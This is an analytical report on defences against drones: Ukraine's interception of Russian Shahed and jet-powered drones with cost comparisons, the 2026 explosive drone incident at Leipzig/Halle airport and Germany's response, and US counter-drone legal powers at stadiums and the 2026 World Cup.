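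Hit counts also don't fully measure harm, because the warhead on some Gerans has grown from about 50 to about 90 kilograms, so a hit in 2025 could do more damage than one in 2023. CSIS's *The Geography of Coercion* found that reported damage rose sharply between 2023 and early 2026, mostly in front-line and southern regions, large cities, and areas with ports, industry or power plants.

### What it costs to stop one drone

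CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* uses a price of $35,000 for a Shahed, while *Over 8,000 drones a month*, from the Ukrainian news site Frontliner, gives $50,000 to $70,000 and puts the price of a Gerbera decoy at $2,000 to $3,000. American budget documents price the newest missile for the Patriot air defence system at about $4 million. Ukraine's interceptor drones, small fast drones that a pilot steers into the attacking drone, cost about $2,300 each, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*.

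These prices give the following cost-exchange ratios if every shot hits.

| Defender's weapon | Against a $35,000 Shahed | Against a $70,000 Shahed | Against a $2,500 decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile, $4 million | 114 | 57 | 1,600 |
| Interceptor drone, $2,300 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.9 |

A Patriot missile costs at least 57 times as much as a Shahed, even at the higher estimate of the Shahed's price. An interceptor drone costs less than a tenth as much as a Shahed. Even at the lower estimate, crews could lose 15 interceptors for each Shahed they bring down before Ukraine spent as much as Russia. This calculation leaves out radars, vehicles and pilots' wages, but they would have to add a great deal to the cost of each interception to reverse the result. Decoys narrow the advantage, because a crew that mistakes a Gerbera decoy for a Shahed spends about as much to bring it down as Russia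 spent on it.

The cost of a successful strike also depends on the share of drones that get through. If a Shahed costs $35,000 and 17.3% get through, Russia pays about $200,000 for each one that does. If only 5% get through, it pays $700,000. CSIS judged the Shahed to be Russia's most cost-effective munition even when fewer than one in ten hit their targets, so a good defence made the attacks more expensive without making them irrational.

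### How Ukraine scaled up interceptors

Ukrainian firms began adapting racing drones to hunt Shaheds around 2024. *Russia's New Cruise Missiles and the Rapid Iteration Trap*, a commentary by Robert Tollast for the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, dates the first recorded kill to May 2025, seven months after tests of an interceptor called the Sting. In September, interceptors brought down 150 drones in a single Russian salvo of 800, about 19% of the total. Guns, helicopters and aircraft shot down others.

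The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, reported that factories began serial production of another interceptor, the Octopus, only in November 2025, after long delays. Russia had already begun to adapt. RUSI's *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine's Air Defences* describes changes in the altitude of Russian flights just as Ukraine was reducing the gun teams that had covered low altitudes. Interceptors had partly replaced those teams, which left a gap that Russia could exploit.

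In April 2026 Russia launched 6,583 drones, 4,335 of them armed, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine*. Launches rose to nearly 7,500 in May, when Ukraine's interception rate peaked at around 95%. If that rate held for the whole month, about 375 drones got through, fewer than half as many as in December, even though Russia launched almost 50% more. At that rate, Russia would have needed about 17,700 launches for as many drones to get through as in December.

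Interceptor drones deserve much of the credit, but their share is hard to establish. Colonel Yurii Ihnat, an Air Force spokesman, told the Kyiv Independent that they were the main focus, but he also credited better-equipped gun teams and the first automated systems. The Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi and a group of open-source analysts collected published evidence of 22,054 interceptions of fixed-wing drones. Militarnyi's *Interceptor Drones Already Shooting Down Jet-Powered Drones* reports that only 1,257 of these interceptions involved long-range Shahed types and ten involved jet-powered drones. This collection does not show the total number of interceptions or the success rate per launch, because units publish only some of their kills and rarely their failures.

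The United States brought in Ukrainian specialists and interceptors to help protect its bases after Iranian drones got past American defences in the Persian Gulf and caused billions of dollars of damage.

### The switch to jets

Euromaidan Press' *Russia turns to 500-km/h Geran-4 jet drones to outrun Kyiv's cheap interceptors* (2026) reports Beskrestnov's estimate that propeller-driven Shaheds stop being worthwhile for Russia once Ukraine intercepts more than 70% to 80% of them. Russia responded with faster drones. The Geran-2 flies at up to about 185 kilometres an hour, while the jet-powered Geran-4, which Russia introduced in May 2026, can reach 500. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, quoted Ukrainian intelligence describing the Geran-4 as a response to the growing success of interceptor drones.

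Jet drones went from rare to a large part of Russia's campaign in a few months. Russia launched 180 of them in all of 2025 and 1,400 between January and mid-June 2026, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine's drone hunters can't keep up with Russia's fastest drones*. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Increases Jet-Powered Drone Attacks on Ukraine Eightfold, Launching 2,800 in August* reports that Russia launched about 2,800 in August, eight times as many as in June. A Ukrainian squadron commander said his interceptors could not routinely chase anything faster than 300 kilometres an hour without running out of battery.

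The increased speed defeated only the cheaper part of the defence. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* points out that Ukraine's expensive missiles already shoot down cruise missiles, so they can also shoot down fast drones. But these missiles are too costly and scarce to use every time. At $4 million each, one Patriot missile for every jet drone launched in August would have cost over $11 billion.

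According to Owl Insight (2026), whose newsletter *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* compiles both sides' daily reports, Russia used 6,421 drones in overnight attacks in November 2026, the latest month with figures. Ukraine stopped 5,284 of them (82%), and 1,137 got past.

| Overnight attacks, November 2026 | Launches | Stopped | Not stopped | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet-powered | 2,809 | 2,062 | 747 | 27% |
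| Propeller-driven and decoys | 3,612 | 3,222 | 390 | 11% |
| Total | 6,421 | 5,284 | 1,137 | 18% |

Jet-powered drones were 44% of the launches and about two thirds of the drones that got through. If they had been as easy to stop as the others, around 690 drones would have got through. The overall share of drones that got through was back near its December 2025 level, but the number was higher because Russia launched more. Owl Insight thinks decoys had become rare by then, so more of the drones that got through were probably armed.

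Results looked slightly better in the last full week of November, when Ukraine's General Staff reported stopping 77% of the jets and 91% of the other drones, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*. The outlet counted 255 jets and about 70 other drones that got past. These figures imply that Russia launched around 1,100 jets that week, a pace of fewer than 5,000 a month. Ukraine's prime minister had warned in mid-November that the month's total could reach 6,500 jets, according to Myronyshena (2026), in *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*.

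### How far to trust the numbers

Ukraine's armed forces have reasons to report high interception rates, for morale and to show allies that the weapons they send are useful. Official totals also differ in what they include. For October 2026, the Ministry of Defence's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 7,143 Shahed-type drones and decoys, while UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Neutralizes Nearly 5,000 Russian Shahed Drones in October, General Staff Says* gives the General Staff's figure of 4,859. The General Staff names only Shahed models, so decoys and the cheaper Gerbera drone may explain the gap.

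The ministry's total for October is also higher than the roughly 5,984 drones that Owl Insight counted in overnight launches that month. Russia evidently launched many drones by day, so the true number of hits in November was probably well above 1,137. Owl Insight's missile count contains an obvious error, since it lists 159 launched and 194 shot down, but its drone totals are at least internally consistent.

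Russian figures are much less useful. Russia's defence ministry said that it destroyed 15,848 Ukrainian drones in November, but it does not publish how many got through, and Ukraine does not publish how many it launched, so the leak rate cannot be calculated. Owl Insight considers the Russian data heavily manipulated and notes that videos of burning targets keep appearing on social media despite the official claims.

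### Whether the defence succeeded

The argument that interceptor drones succeeded begins with their cost. They passed Nitze's test against the propeller-driven Shahed, because stopping one more Shahed cost far less than launching one more. Russia then had to redesign the airframe, change its production lines and pay more for each drone. Total launches fell from nearly 7,500 in May to fewer than 5,000 in July, though they rose again by November. Ukraine still stopped more than four in five of the new mixture of drones.

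This success lasted only a few months, which is an argument against relying on it. Interception peaked in about May 2026, the month in which Russia introduced the Geran-4, and by August the interceptors that Ukraine had built in such numbers were too slow to stop much of the attack. An Iranian jet-powered Shahed had appeared over Ukraine as early as January 2024, and Tollast writes that Ukrainian analysts warned early in 2025 that Russia was about to leap ahead and were not heeded. The first jet-powered interceptor entered service on 21 August 2026. According to MiGFlug's *Alexa Spatium*, a Ukrainian official told the Wall Street Journal that the country had only a few hundred drones able to catch the newest Gerans and needed thousands.

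Ukrainian engineers are more optimistic than Tollast about intercepting the jets. One told the Kyiv Independent that his team already had prototypes fast enough to catch them, that the prototypes cost little more than existing models, and that the jets cost Russia much more than the old Shaheds did. Tollast argues, in effect, that quick modification has limits, and that jet engines and the factories to build them take years to develop. The official's few hundred interceptors are evidence for Tollast's view on timing, but not against the engineer's claims about price, which will matter more if the war lasts long enough for production to catch up.

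The published interception rates cannot settle this, because they do not show what brought each jet down. If cheap interceptors account for most of the 2,062 kills in November, the defence is already recovering. If expensive missiles do, Ukraine is holding its leak rate down with weapons it cannot replace quickly, and that rate could rise even if Russian drones do not change further.

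## The explosive drone at Leipzig/Halle airport

On the evening of 4 August 2026, a drone carrying explosives flew into Leipzig/Halle airport, in the eastern German state of Saxony, and ended up beside a Ukrainian cargo plane. A bus driver noticed it about four hours later. The bomb did not go off. The German government blames Russia, which denies involvement. Ukraine expects Russian drones every night and has built networks of acoustic sensors to detect them, but Germany is not at war, and the airport had nothing comparable.

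The airport was an obvious target. It is a major hub for the logistics company DHL, and the Ukrainian carrier Antonov Airlines has operated from it since 2022. NATO countries also charter heavy transport aircraft there. In July 2024 a parcel containing an incendiary device set fire to a DHL container at the airport, and investigators believe the device's makers meant it to ignite in mid-air, according to DW's *Germany* (2026). Earlier, on an evening in October 2023, unknown people repeatedly flew a drone over the airport's secure area, according to a police notice from Medienservice Sachsen, the state's press service. A logistics worker reported the drone, and the airport halted flights for 11 minutes.

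### The night of 4 August

Security cameras recorded the drone at about 19:30, according to *Bericht* (2026), an article on the aviation news site aero.de that cites the newspaper *Bild*. Euronews' *Explosive drone at Leipzig airport* (2026), citing the weekly *Die Zeit*, reports that the drone flew into the wing of an Antonov plane, bounced off and fell to the ground in the footage, and that the explosives seem to have come loose. The plane was carrying ammunition that had arrived from France and was awaiting onward transport, according to *Armed drone found at Leipzig Airport*, an analysis by the Warsaw think tank OSW.

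The bus driver found the drone at about 23:40, but accounts differ on whether it was flying. Reuters' *Bus driver kicked explosive drone out of the air at German airport* (2026) reports that the lawmaker Detlef Seif praised the driver for kicking at a low-flying drone. The Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) says the drone was lying on the ground. The BKA's version is more likely, because it fits the reported footage and because few small battery-powered drones can stay in the air for even an hour.

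If the drone had already hit the plane at 19:30, the driver came too late to stop the attack, and the bomb had failed on its own. The Irish Times' *How luck, not security, prevented disaster at Leipzig airport* (2026) credits both a defective detonator and the alert driver. OSW also considers a faulty detonator the most likely reason the bomb did not explode, and DW reported that the detonator had apparently broken off. In *Ermittlungen durch Generalstaatsanwaltschaft Dresden und LKA Sachsen nach Sprengstofffund am Flughafen Leipzig/Halle* (2026), the regional prosecutors and the state police say only that a federal police bomb squad removed the detonator. None of these accounts credits a defence system with stopping the drone.

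The airport then suspended all flights. A DHL freighter coming in to land had to climb away because the runway had closed, and it struck something in the air. It landed in Hanover with minor damage. Prosecutors suspect it hit a second drone, but nobody has recovered one, according to Euromaidan Press' *Germany blames Moscow for Leipzig drone attack, closes consulate and cultural center*. The northern runway reopened at 1:55. On 14 August a third drone turned up in a field at Kabelsketal, outside the airport, and investigators later found about 50 grams of suspected military explosive there.

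### What Germany already had

Germany had already taken steps against the threat. In December 2025 the interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, set up a federal police counter-drone unit with about 130 posts, and a joint centre in Berlin where the police forces, the intelligence services and the army pool information around the clock. In March 2026 Germany amended its air security law to give the army more power to shoot down drones. The government planned to equip eight large airports with counter-drone systems: Frankfurt, Munich, Berlin, Düsseldorf, Hamburg, Cologne/Bonn, Stuttgart and Leipzig/Halle. In August, according to OSW, only Frankfurt's system was fully installed.

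Coverage among the eight airports was one in eight, so even a perfect system at Frankfurt would have left seven of them open. The attackers chose their airport because they wanted a Ukrainian plane, and coverage for that target was zero.

Whether Leipzig/Halle should have come first depends on the danger in question. Germany's air traffic control service recorded 145 drone incidents at or near airports in the first half of 2026, 18 of them at Leipzig/Halle. Even if all 145 had occurred at the eight airports on the list, that number would have been about average. The Ukrainian planes and the parcel fire of 2024 set the airport apart much more clearly. Frankfurt handles more passengers and more cargo, which is a sensible reason to start there if the danger is a stray drone hitting an airliner, but a weaker one if the danger is sabotage.

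The federal unit and a second joint centre, which Dobrindt had opened in June to deal with sabotage and similar threats, became involved only after the bus driver's discovery. A statement by Saxony's interior minister, *Innenminister Armin Schuster zu den Ereignissen am Flughafen Leipzig/Halle* (Sächsisches Staatsministerium des Innern, 2026), lists both among the investigating bodies.

The equipment that had arrived was also limited. Manuel Atug, who speaks for an independent group of experts on critical infrastructure, said in DW's *Can Germany defend itself against drone attacks?* (2026) that the airport systems "are more like detection systems" and had not intercepted a single drone. A defence has to detect a drone and then stop it in time, so its efficacy is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of stopping a detected drone. If a system detects 80% of drones and stops half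 of those, its efficacy is 0.4. If it can stop none, its efficacy against an attack like this is zero. It is still useful, because an alarm at 19:30 would have let the airport clear people away from a plane full of ammunition four hours earlier.

After the attack, Dobrindt decided to enlarge the federal unit to 300 posts at eight locations instead of 130 at four. The Interior Ministry said that all eight airports would have mobile counter-drone equipment by the end of 2026. OSW puts the planned spending on equipment and staff at more than €100 million a year. Under the ministry's deadline, deployment would take about a year from the unit's founding, and the attack came eight months into that period. Mobile equipment is also a weaker commitment than a finished installation like Frankfurt's.

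Dobrindt does not expect the work to end even then. He told reporters that when people design drones to get past the technology, "the technology itself must be continuously upgraded", so Germany will have to keep paying for upgrades.

### Why sensors miss small drones

Nico Lange, a security expert, told DW that Germany lacks the sensors to spot all types of drone, "especially low-flying, slow drones". Most air surveillance was built to track large, fast, high-flying aircraft that carry transmitters reporting their position. A small drone has none of these features. Four kinds of sensor can be used to look for small drones, each with a different weakness.

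| Sensor | What it picks up | Why it misses some drones | What causes false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Radio waves that bounce off the drone | A small drone reflects little, and buildings and the ground hide or blur whatever flies low | Birds and moving vehicles |
| Radio receiver | Signals between the drone and its pilot | Some drones send no such signals | Other radio equipment and hobbyists' drones |
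| Microphone | The noise of the rotors | Its range is short, and aircraft engines drown out the sound | Other small motors |
| Camera, including heat-sensing types | The drone's image | It needs a clear view, tolerable weather and something or someone to recognise the drone | Birds and the lights of distant aircraft |

The trade-off that Sarah Kreps described, in which more sensitive equipment also picks up every bird, is severe at an airport because real drones are rare. Suppose that all 18 incidents at Leipzig/Halle were real drones, about one every ten days, and that a sensor detects 90% of drones and raises two false alarms a day. Both sensor figures are invented but not unreasonable. Over half a year, the sensor would give about 16 true alarms and 362 false ones, so only about 4% of its alarms would be real. Staff who get two false alarms a day will soon stop responding urgently.

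Airports therefore combine sensors and act only when two of them detect a drone. If a second sensor also detects 90% of drones and confirms one in 50 of the first one's false alarms, false alarms fall from 362 to about seven, and two thirds of the remaining alarms are real. But the pair detects only 81% of drones (0.9 × 0.9), so the expected number of missed drones rises from about two to more than three. This assumes that the sensors fail independently, but in practice the radar and the camera may both miss a drone flying low behind a hangar.

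The European Association for Unmanned Aviation, an industry body, wants every aircraft and drone to carry a transmitter that makes it electronically visible. That would cut false alarms, since police could identify lawful drones and concentrate on the rest. It would not reveal a saboteur's drone, because the saboteur would leave the transmitter off.

The one sensor that worked at Leipzig/Halle was a camera. It recorded the drone at about 19:30, but nobody acted on the footage for four hours. Footage that investigators watch the next day does not count as localisation. Software that checked every camera for drones would have helped, but it would also have had to distinguish them from birds.

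### Closing an airport on suspicion

The best-known example of the opposite error, reacting to a drone that may not be there, is the closure of London's Gatwick airport in December 2018. Staff reported drones near the runway on the evening of 19 December, and new sightings kept the airport shut for most of the next day and a half. The closure disrupted about 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers. A few days later a senior detective said publicly that there might never have been a drone, but the police then insisted that there had been one.

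Sussex Police closed the investigation in September 2019 without a suspect. They counted 129 reported sightings, 109 of them from witnesses they considered credible, such as pilots and airport staff. No verified photograph or video of the drone has emerged. The number of witnesses is a good argument that something was there at the start, but they were not independent, because everyone at the airport had heard about the drone and was looking for it. The police also flew their own drones during the search, and the chief constable conceded that people could have mistaken them for the intruding drone. Officers held a local couple for about 36 hours and released them without charge, and the force later paid them £200,000.

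It can nonetheless be rational to close an airport on weak evidence. Suppose a closure costs €2 million and a drone bringing down an airliner would cost €1 billion, counting the lives lost. Closing is then worth the money whenever the chance of a crash is above one in 500. When someone reports a light in the sky, airport managers can rarely be confident that the chance is lower than that, so they close. This means that anyone who can produce such a light can force a closure. In October 2025 drone sightings disrupted flights at Munich for several hours and stranded many passengers. *Bild* claimed that they were military reconnaissance drones. Fakti's *Military drones spotted over Munich airport* (2025), which relays that report, adds that a police helicopter looked for the operator and found nobody.

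The calculation works for a drone that might hit an aircraft in flight. It works less well for an attack on a parked plane, because closing the runway does not protect it. At Leipzig/Halle the closure may have added to the danger, because the DHL freighter hit the unknown object after breaking off its landing. Closing was still the right decision with a bomb lying near the runway. But an airport that closes needs a safe place to send incoming aircraft, and that night nobody knew what else was in the air.

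### Finding the operator

German authorities usually fail to identify who was flying a drone near an airport, or why, according to OSW. Distance explains much of this. If the pilot could be anywhere within five kilometres, the police have to search nearly 80 square kilometres, and at ten kilometres the area is four times as large. The flight may last only minutes. An airport with a suitable radio receiver can sometimes work out the direction of the pilot's signal, but only while the pilot is transmitting. If the drone follows a stored route, the pilot may have left by the time it arrives.

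The Leipzig investigators got further through ordinary detective work, which took months. According to *Bundesanwaltschaft zieht Ermittlungen an sich* (2026), another aero.de report, federal prosecutors took over the case on 6 August, suspecting an attempt to cause an explosion and dangerous interference with air traffic. Euronews wrote that *Bild* and *Die Zeit* had reported that DNA traces on the drone matched an entry in a European database, that the trail led to Lithuania, and that the same DNA had appeared in the investigation of the 2024 parcel fire.

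Zoria (2026), in *A Russian intelligence operative and a Belarusian petty criminal*, reports that German files name two suspects, one of whom handled preparation and logistics and the other of whom left a scrap of glove on the equipment used to fly the drone. Euronews' *Drone attack on Leipzig* (2026) adds that one suspect reportedly has links to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

*Personenfahndung nach Drohnenangriff auf Leipzig/Halle* (2026), also on aero.de, reports that by 6 November the BKA had identified two suspects and was looking for a third person. The BKA had also found a suspected launch site on a track between two villages, and more suspected equipment near an industrial estate. The third person had ridden around the area on an electric bicycle between 31 July and 4 August, wearing a thick jacket, gloves and a hood in midsummer. The BKA published an AI-generated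 picture of the rider and asked for witnesses.

### Blaming Russia

On 1 September, before any arrest, Dobrindt and the foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, announced that Russia was responsible. *Germany blames Russia for attempted drone attack at Leipzig airport* (Moulson, 2026) reports Dobrindt as saying that the drone's configuration, components, explosives and detonator resembled those in other Russian operations and in the war in Ukraine, and that intelligence pointed to people who had acted for Russian state bodies. He said the planning showed great technical skill, but the organisers seemed to have left the execution to "low-level" agents.

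Russia's foreign ministry called the accusation a pretext and said that Germany had presented no convincing evidence. *Germany blames Russia for attempted airport drone attack* (Burke and Ford, 2026) reports that President Vladimir Putin claimed someone had planted the proof. The ministry's complaint about evidence has some force, since the German government has announced its conclusions without releasing the intelligence behind them. Similar components are also weak evidence by themselves, because parts are not hard to get from a war that uses thousands of drones a month. The reported DNA match and the suspect with GRU links are stronger evidence, and the choice of target also suggests Russian involvement. No court has tested any of this evidence, but Russian involvement is by far the most likely explanation.

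Germany's response was a countermeasure meant to reduce the number of attacks. According to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Statement by Foreign Minister Wadephul at a joint press conference* (2026), Germany would close the Russian consulate in Bonn, end the lease of a Russian cultural centre in Berlin, tighten entry controls for Russians and propose new EU sanctions. If the agents are as low-level as Dobrindt thinks, their employers can easily replace them, and arrests alone will not deter anyone. It is doubtful that the loss of a consulate will either. The Associated Press has counted around 200 acts of sabotage and other hostile activity in Europe since the invasion that Western officials attribute to Russia, and they continued through many rounds of sanctions.

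### Sixteen police forces, the federal police and the army

Germany has 16 state police forces, and each is initially responsible for suspicious drones over its own state. The federal police may step in only when a drone moves over a large airport or a railway facility, and the army protects its own bases. The drone at Leipzig/Halle probably took off from a country track, where Saxony's police were responsible, and crossed into federal police territory at the airport. The third drone lay across the state border in Saxony-Anhalt. A drone can cross from one force's territory to another's in a minute or two, and officers have only that long to decide what to do about it.

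Since March 2026 the army has been allowed to shoot down drones outside its own premises, but only to prevent "a particularly serious disaster" and only if the police ask for its help. So while the drone is on its way, somebody must judge how serious the disaster would be. In August the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, was considering a change to the Federal Police Act that would give the federal police wider powers, including to shoot down drones. The government expected it to pass in the autumn, but the Bundesrat, which represents the states, also has to agree.

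Irene Mihalic, a Green member of the Bundestag and former police officer, called the confusion over responsibilities "a substantial danger", and her party wants the federal police to take the lead. The case for a single authority is sound, but having one would have changed nothing on 4 August, because for four hours nobody on duty knew that there was a drone. Clearer powers will matter a lot once the sensors are in place, because a warning is useless if the people who receive it are not allowed to act on it.

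Some politicians wanted soldiers to guard the airports instead. A Defence Ministry spokesperson answered that the army already struggled to protect its own sites, which have tens of thousands of kilometres of fencing, and that promising to guard civilian infrastructure around the clock would create "a false sense of security that we could never achieve". The ministry had a motive to say this because it did not want the job, but the available figures support its argument. The BKA recorded more than 1,000 suspicious drone flights in 2025, while the German Aerospace Centre counted 226 incidents at airports. If the two counts are comparable, more than three quarters of the flights were over ports, factories, barracks and other places that the eight-airport plan does not cover.

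Staffing is another limit. Keeping one post occupied day and night takes about five people, so the enlarged federal unit of 300 would have around 60 on duty at a time, or seven or eight at each of its eight locations. The Interior Ministry wants the unit to "be on site quickly and flexibly when needed". That could work against a drone that circles an airport for an evening, as one did at Leipzig/Halle in 2023, but a team would have to be there already to stop a drone that flies straight from a country track into the wing of a parked plane.

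## Counter-drone powers at American stadiums

Leipzig/Halle Airport had no equipment that could stop a drone. In the United States, the FBI was already using such equipment at the Super Bowl and in Times Square on New Year's Eve. But until December 2025, local police who used the same devices at an ordinary football game could have been committing a federal crime.

The National Football League (NFL) counted about a dozen unauthorised drone flights near its stadiums in the 2017 season and 2,845 in 2023. Route Fifty's *Defense law includes expanded counter-drone authority* (2026) reports about 2,300 for 2024. Most of the pilots were probably hobbyists taking photographs. But one man dropped leaflets on the crowds at two games in California on the same afternoon, and Wiegmann (2022), a Justice Department official, told the Senate that someone with worse intentions could have dropped explosives.

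### Laws written for airliners and telephones

American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so destroying one can be the same offence as sabotaging an airliner. Tracking a drone can also be illegal if the tracker reads the signals between the drone and its pilot, because that can count as wiretapping. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) and on *Supporting State, Local, and Tribal Efforts to Counter Drone Threats* (2026) from the FCC, the federal agency that regulates radio.

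| What an officer might do | Law that could forbid it |
|---|---|
| Shoot down or damage the drone | Aircraft Sabotage Act |
| Read the signals between drone and pilot | Wiretap Act and Pen/Trap Statute |
| Take over the drone's controls | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and laws against seizing aircraft |
| Jam the signals | Section 333 of the Communications Act, which forbids deliberate radio interference |

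The criminal laws apply to government officials as well as private citizens. A judge can authorise a wiretap, but an officer has no time to get a court order while a drone is crossing the car park.

Many stadiums used cameras, radar and microphones to detect drones, which required no legal exemption. The law barred them from using receivers that decode a drone's control signal and can show where the pilot is standing.

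The Preventing Emerging Threats Act of 2018 exempted the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) from laws that would otherwise have kept them from tracking and disabling drones at certain events and sites. The Defense and Energy departments had separate powers to protect their own sites, and no department could easily stand in for another. The 2018 Act did not provide for permanent protection of civilian airports or power plants, and it gave local police no power to act against drones.

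### How few events got protection

CSIS's *Playbook or Rental?* (2026) reports that stadiums and other venues have asked the FBI and DHS for counter-drone help 121,000 times since 2018 and received it 77 times, or about once in 1,570 requests.

The 121,000 figure probably overstates the demand. It matches the number of events in Wiegmann's testimony for which officials had requested a security rating, a step that made federal drone protection possible. Many of these requests were probably routine. Wiegmann said the FBI had protected 70 of the events.

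Three years later, Hardee and Torphy (2025), from the Justice Department and the FBI, told the Senate that the FBI had run 73 operations and that more than 240,000 events could have qualified. They put the share at 0.05%, but 73 out of 240,000 is 0.03%. The FBI is also unlikely to have added only three operations in three years, since the Super Bowl alone would account for that many. This total and the earlier one probably count different things, but no plausible correction would raise coverage above a fraction of 1%.

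The FBI protected the events that were the most tempting targets, so the percentage understates the value of its work. But an attacker who would have settled for any crowd had thousands of unprotected games to choose from.

Even at protected events, the teams seldom tried to stop a drone. Hardee and Torphy reported 1,210 illegal flights, about 17 per event. The FBI located the pilot in 377 cases and tried to interfere with the drone in 173.

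### What the new law allows

President Trump signed the SAFER SKIES Act on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. It lets trained state, local and tribal police and prison officers track drones and, if a drone poses a credible threat, disable or seize it. The Justice Department and DHS issued the rule implementing the Act on 1 July 2026, before the public could comment on it.

The rule creates two certificates. The one for detection and warning requires an online course of about 90 minutes that ends with a 20-question test. The one for stopping drones, which the rule calls mitigation, requires two weeks at the FBI's National Counter-UAS Training Center in Huntsville, Alabama. The officer who operates the equipment must also hold a drone pilot's licence, and an uncertified officer may not operate it under a certified colleague's supervision. Private security guards and other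 contractors may maintain the equipment but may not operate it against a drone.

Departments may use only approved equipment. *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026), from the security professionals' association ASIS International, reports that federal agencies had listed 21 systems from seven vendors. The approved types are receivers that intercept control signals, devices that take over the drone, and jammers. All of them work by radio, so they would do little against the fibre-optic drones that Russia and Ukraine adopted to escape jamming. A company that develops projectiles for shooting down drones made this point in an early public comment on the rule. The company has a commercial interest in the argument, but the use of fibre-optic drones in the war supports it.

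Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out most of the paperwork.

| Deadline | What a department must do |
|---|---|
| 30 days before an operation to stop drones | Notify the FBI through an online portal |
| 7 days before | Submit a plan signed by a senior official and certified by a lawyer |
| Within 5 minutes of switching the system on | Tell air traffic control |
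| Within 48 hours of acting against a drone | Report what happened |
| Within 180 days | Delete intercepted signals, with some exceptions |

Departments that knowingly skip the required notices can be fined up to $100,000 per violation. The paperwork suits a football season because fixtures are known months ahead. A site with continuing operations can get a standing plan for up to a year.

While a drone is in the air, the Code of Federal Regulations (2026) mainly requires the certified officers closest to the situation to judge whether that drone poses a credible threat. They must choose the least disruptive method that would work, and they may not act if doing so would endanger the public more than the drone does.

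### The World Cup

The United States hosted 78 matches of the men's football World Cup in 11 cities between 11 June and 19 July 2026. The rule took effect on 1 July, the 21st day of the 39-day tournament. On the normal timetable, a police department that filed its notice that day could have run its first operation on 31 July, 12 days after the final.

Funding had come much faster. The Federal Emergency Management Agency awarded $250 million to the host states and the Washington area on 30 December 2025, less than two weeks after Trump signed the Act and 25 days after applications closed.

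Few state and local officers were trained to counter drones. Olson (2026), the FBI's coordinator for the tournament, told the Senate in April that the Huntsville school had certified 45 and would reach 61 by the opening match. Even if all 61 worked in the host cities, each city would have fewer than six on average to cover stadiums, fan festivals, team hotels and training grounds. Because the rule was not ready, the FBI swore these officers in as temporary federal officers who could act only under its supervision. The FBI ran the defence in Los Angeles, Miami and New York, and DHS ran it in the other eight cities.

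Eight days before the first match, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told a House committee that "everybody's a little behind" on counter-drone measures. His department had set up its office for buying counter-drone equipment only in January.

DHS and the FBI recorded more than 600 incursions by 20 June. DefenseScoop's *One year in, America's counter-drone task force* (2026) reports that by the end, federal agencies had detected more than 1,600 unauthorised drones, seized more than 700, opened about 120 cases and arrested a dozen people. FedScoop's *FBI counter-drone training isn't keeping pace with demand* (2026) adds that officers took action against drones in flight more than 400 times. Even if every action led to a seizure, officers must have obtained around 300 drones another way, most likely by finding the pilot. That supports the case for letting more police use detection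 equipment, which is cheaper and needs less training than equipment for stopping drones in flight.

More than half of the detected drones were not seized, but many of them may have flown off by themselves or after a warning, so this share does not measure how often the defenses failed. It is also weak evidence about how they would perform against a determined attacker, since CSIS observed during the tournament that only hobbyists had tested the system. The danger was real, though. On 16 June prosecutors unsealed charges against five men accused of plotting to fly drones loaded with explosives over a martial-arts event at the White House.

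Officials discussed the lessons at a summit in Virginia on 21 August. Steven Willoughby of DHS said agents had spoken to nearly every pilot whose drone they seized, and compared the work to airport screening, where terrorists do not identify themselves. DroneXL (2026), a news site for drone pilots, drew a different conclusion from the dozen arrests. It said most of the pilots had not checked for flight restrictions, so the government should invest in better warnings and in software that keeps drones out of restricted areas, neither of which would stop a deliberate attacker.

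Charles Werner runs DroneResponders, a non-profit for emergency services that use drones. He told FedScoop that several departments that had sent one officer for training needed to cover 16 hours but managed six, because the trained officer also had other duties. Counting certified agencies would therefore overstate coverage, since a certified agency may not have a trained officer available to protect a stadium.

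### Reasons for the limits

The old laws had some justification. American forces learned to bring down drones mostly in deserts, at sea and along the border, where there is little below to hit. Over a full stadium, a falling drone or a stray interceptor can hurt the people the defence is meant to protect. One of the World Cup systems therefore caught drones in a net and towed them away, and another took over the controls and landed the drone at a chosen spot. Officials told CSIS that they had about 90 seconds after detecting a drone to decide what to do.

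Jamming carries its own risk, because police, paramedics and tens of thousands of spectators depend on radio at a stadium. DHS warned in May that uncoordinated counter-drone systems could interfere with one another and leave gaps in coverage. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Agencies Establish Framework for State, Local Counter-Drone Operations* (2026) reports that CTIA, the trade body for mobile networks, has asked the FCC to reconsider its permissions. CTIA argues that FCC staff departed from the commission's interpretation of the jamming ban.

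The danger to aircraft became clear in Texas in February 2026. The Pentagon had let Customs and Border Protection (CBP) use an anti-drone laser without notifying the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which manages civilian airspace. Late on 10 February the FAA closed the airspace over El Paso for a planned ten days, but reopened it within hours. The Trump administration said it had been responding to Mexican cartel drones. NPR (2026), citing an unnamed official, reported that the object CBP had shot down appeared to be a party balloon.

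On 26 February the military fired the laser at a drone that seemed threatening. Lawmakers told the Associated Press that the drone belonged to Customs and Border Protection (Funk and Toropin, 2026, *US military uses laser to take down CBP drone, lawmakers say*). The FAA closed more airspace, this time about 50 miles south-east of El Paso.

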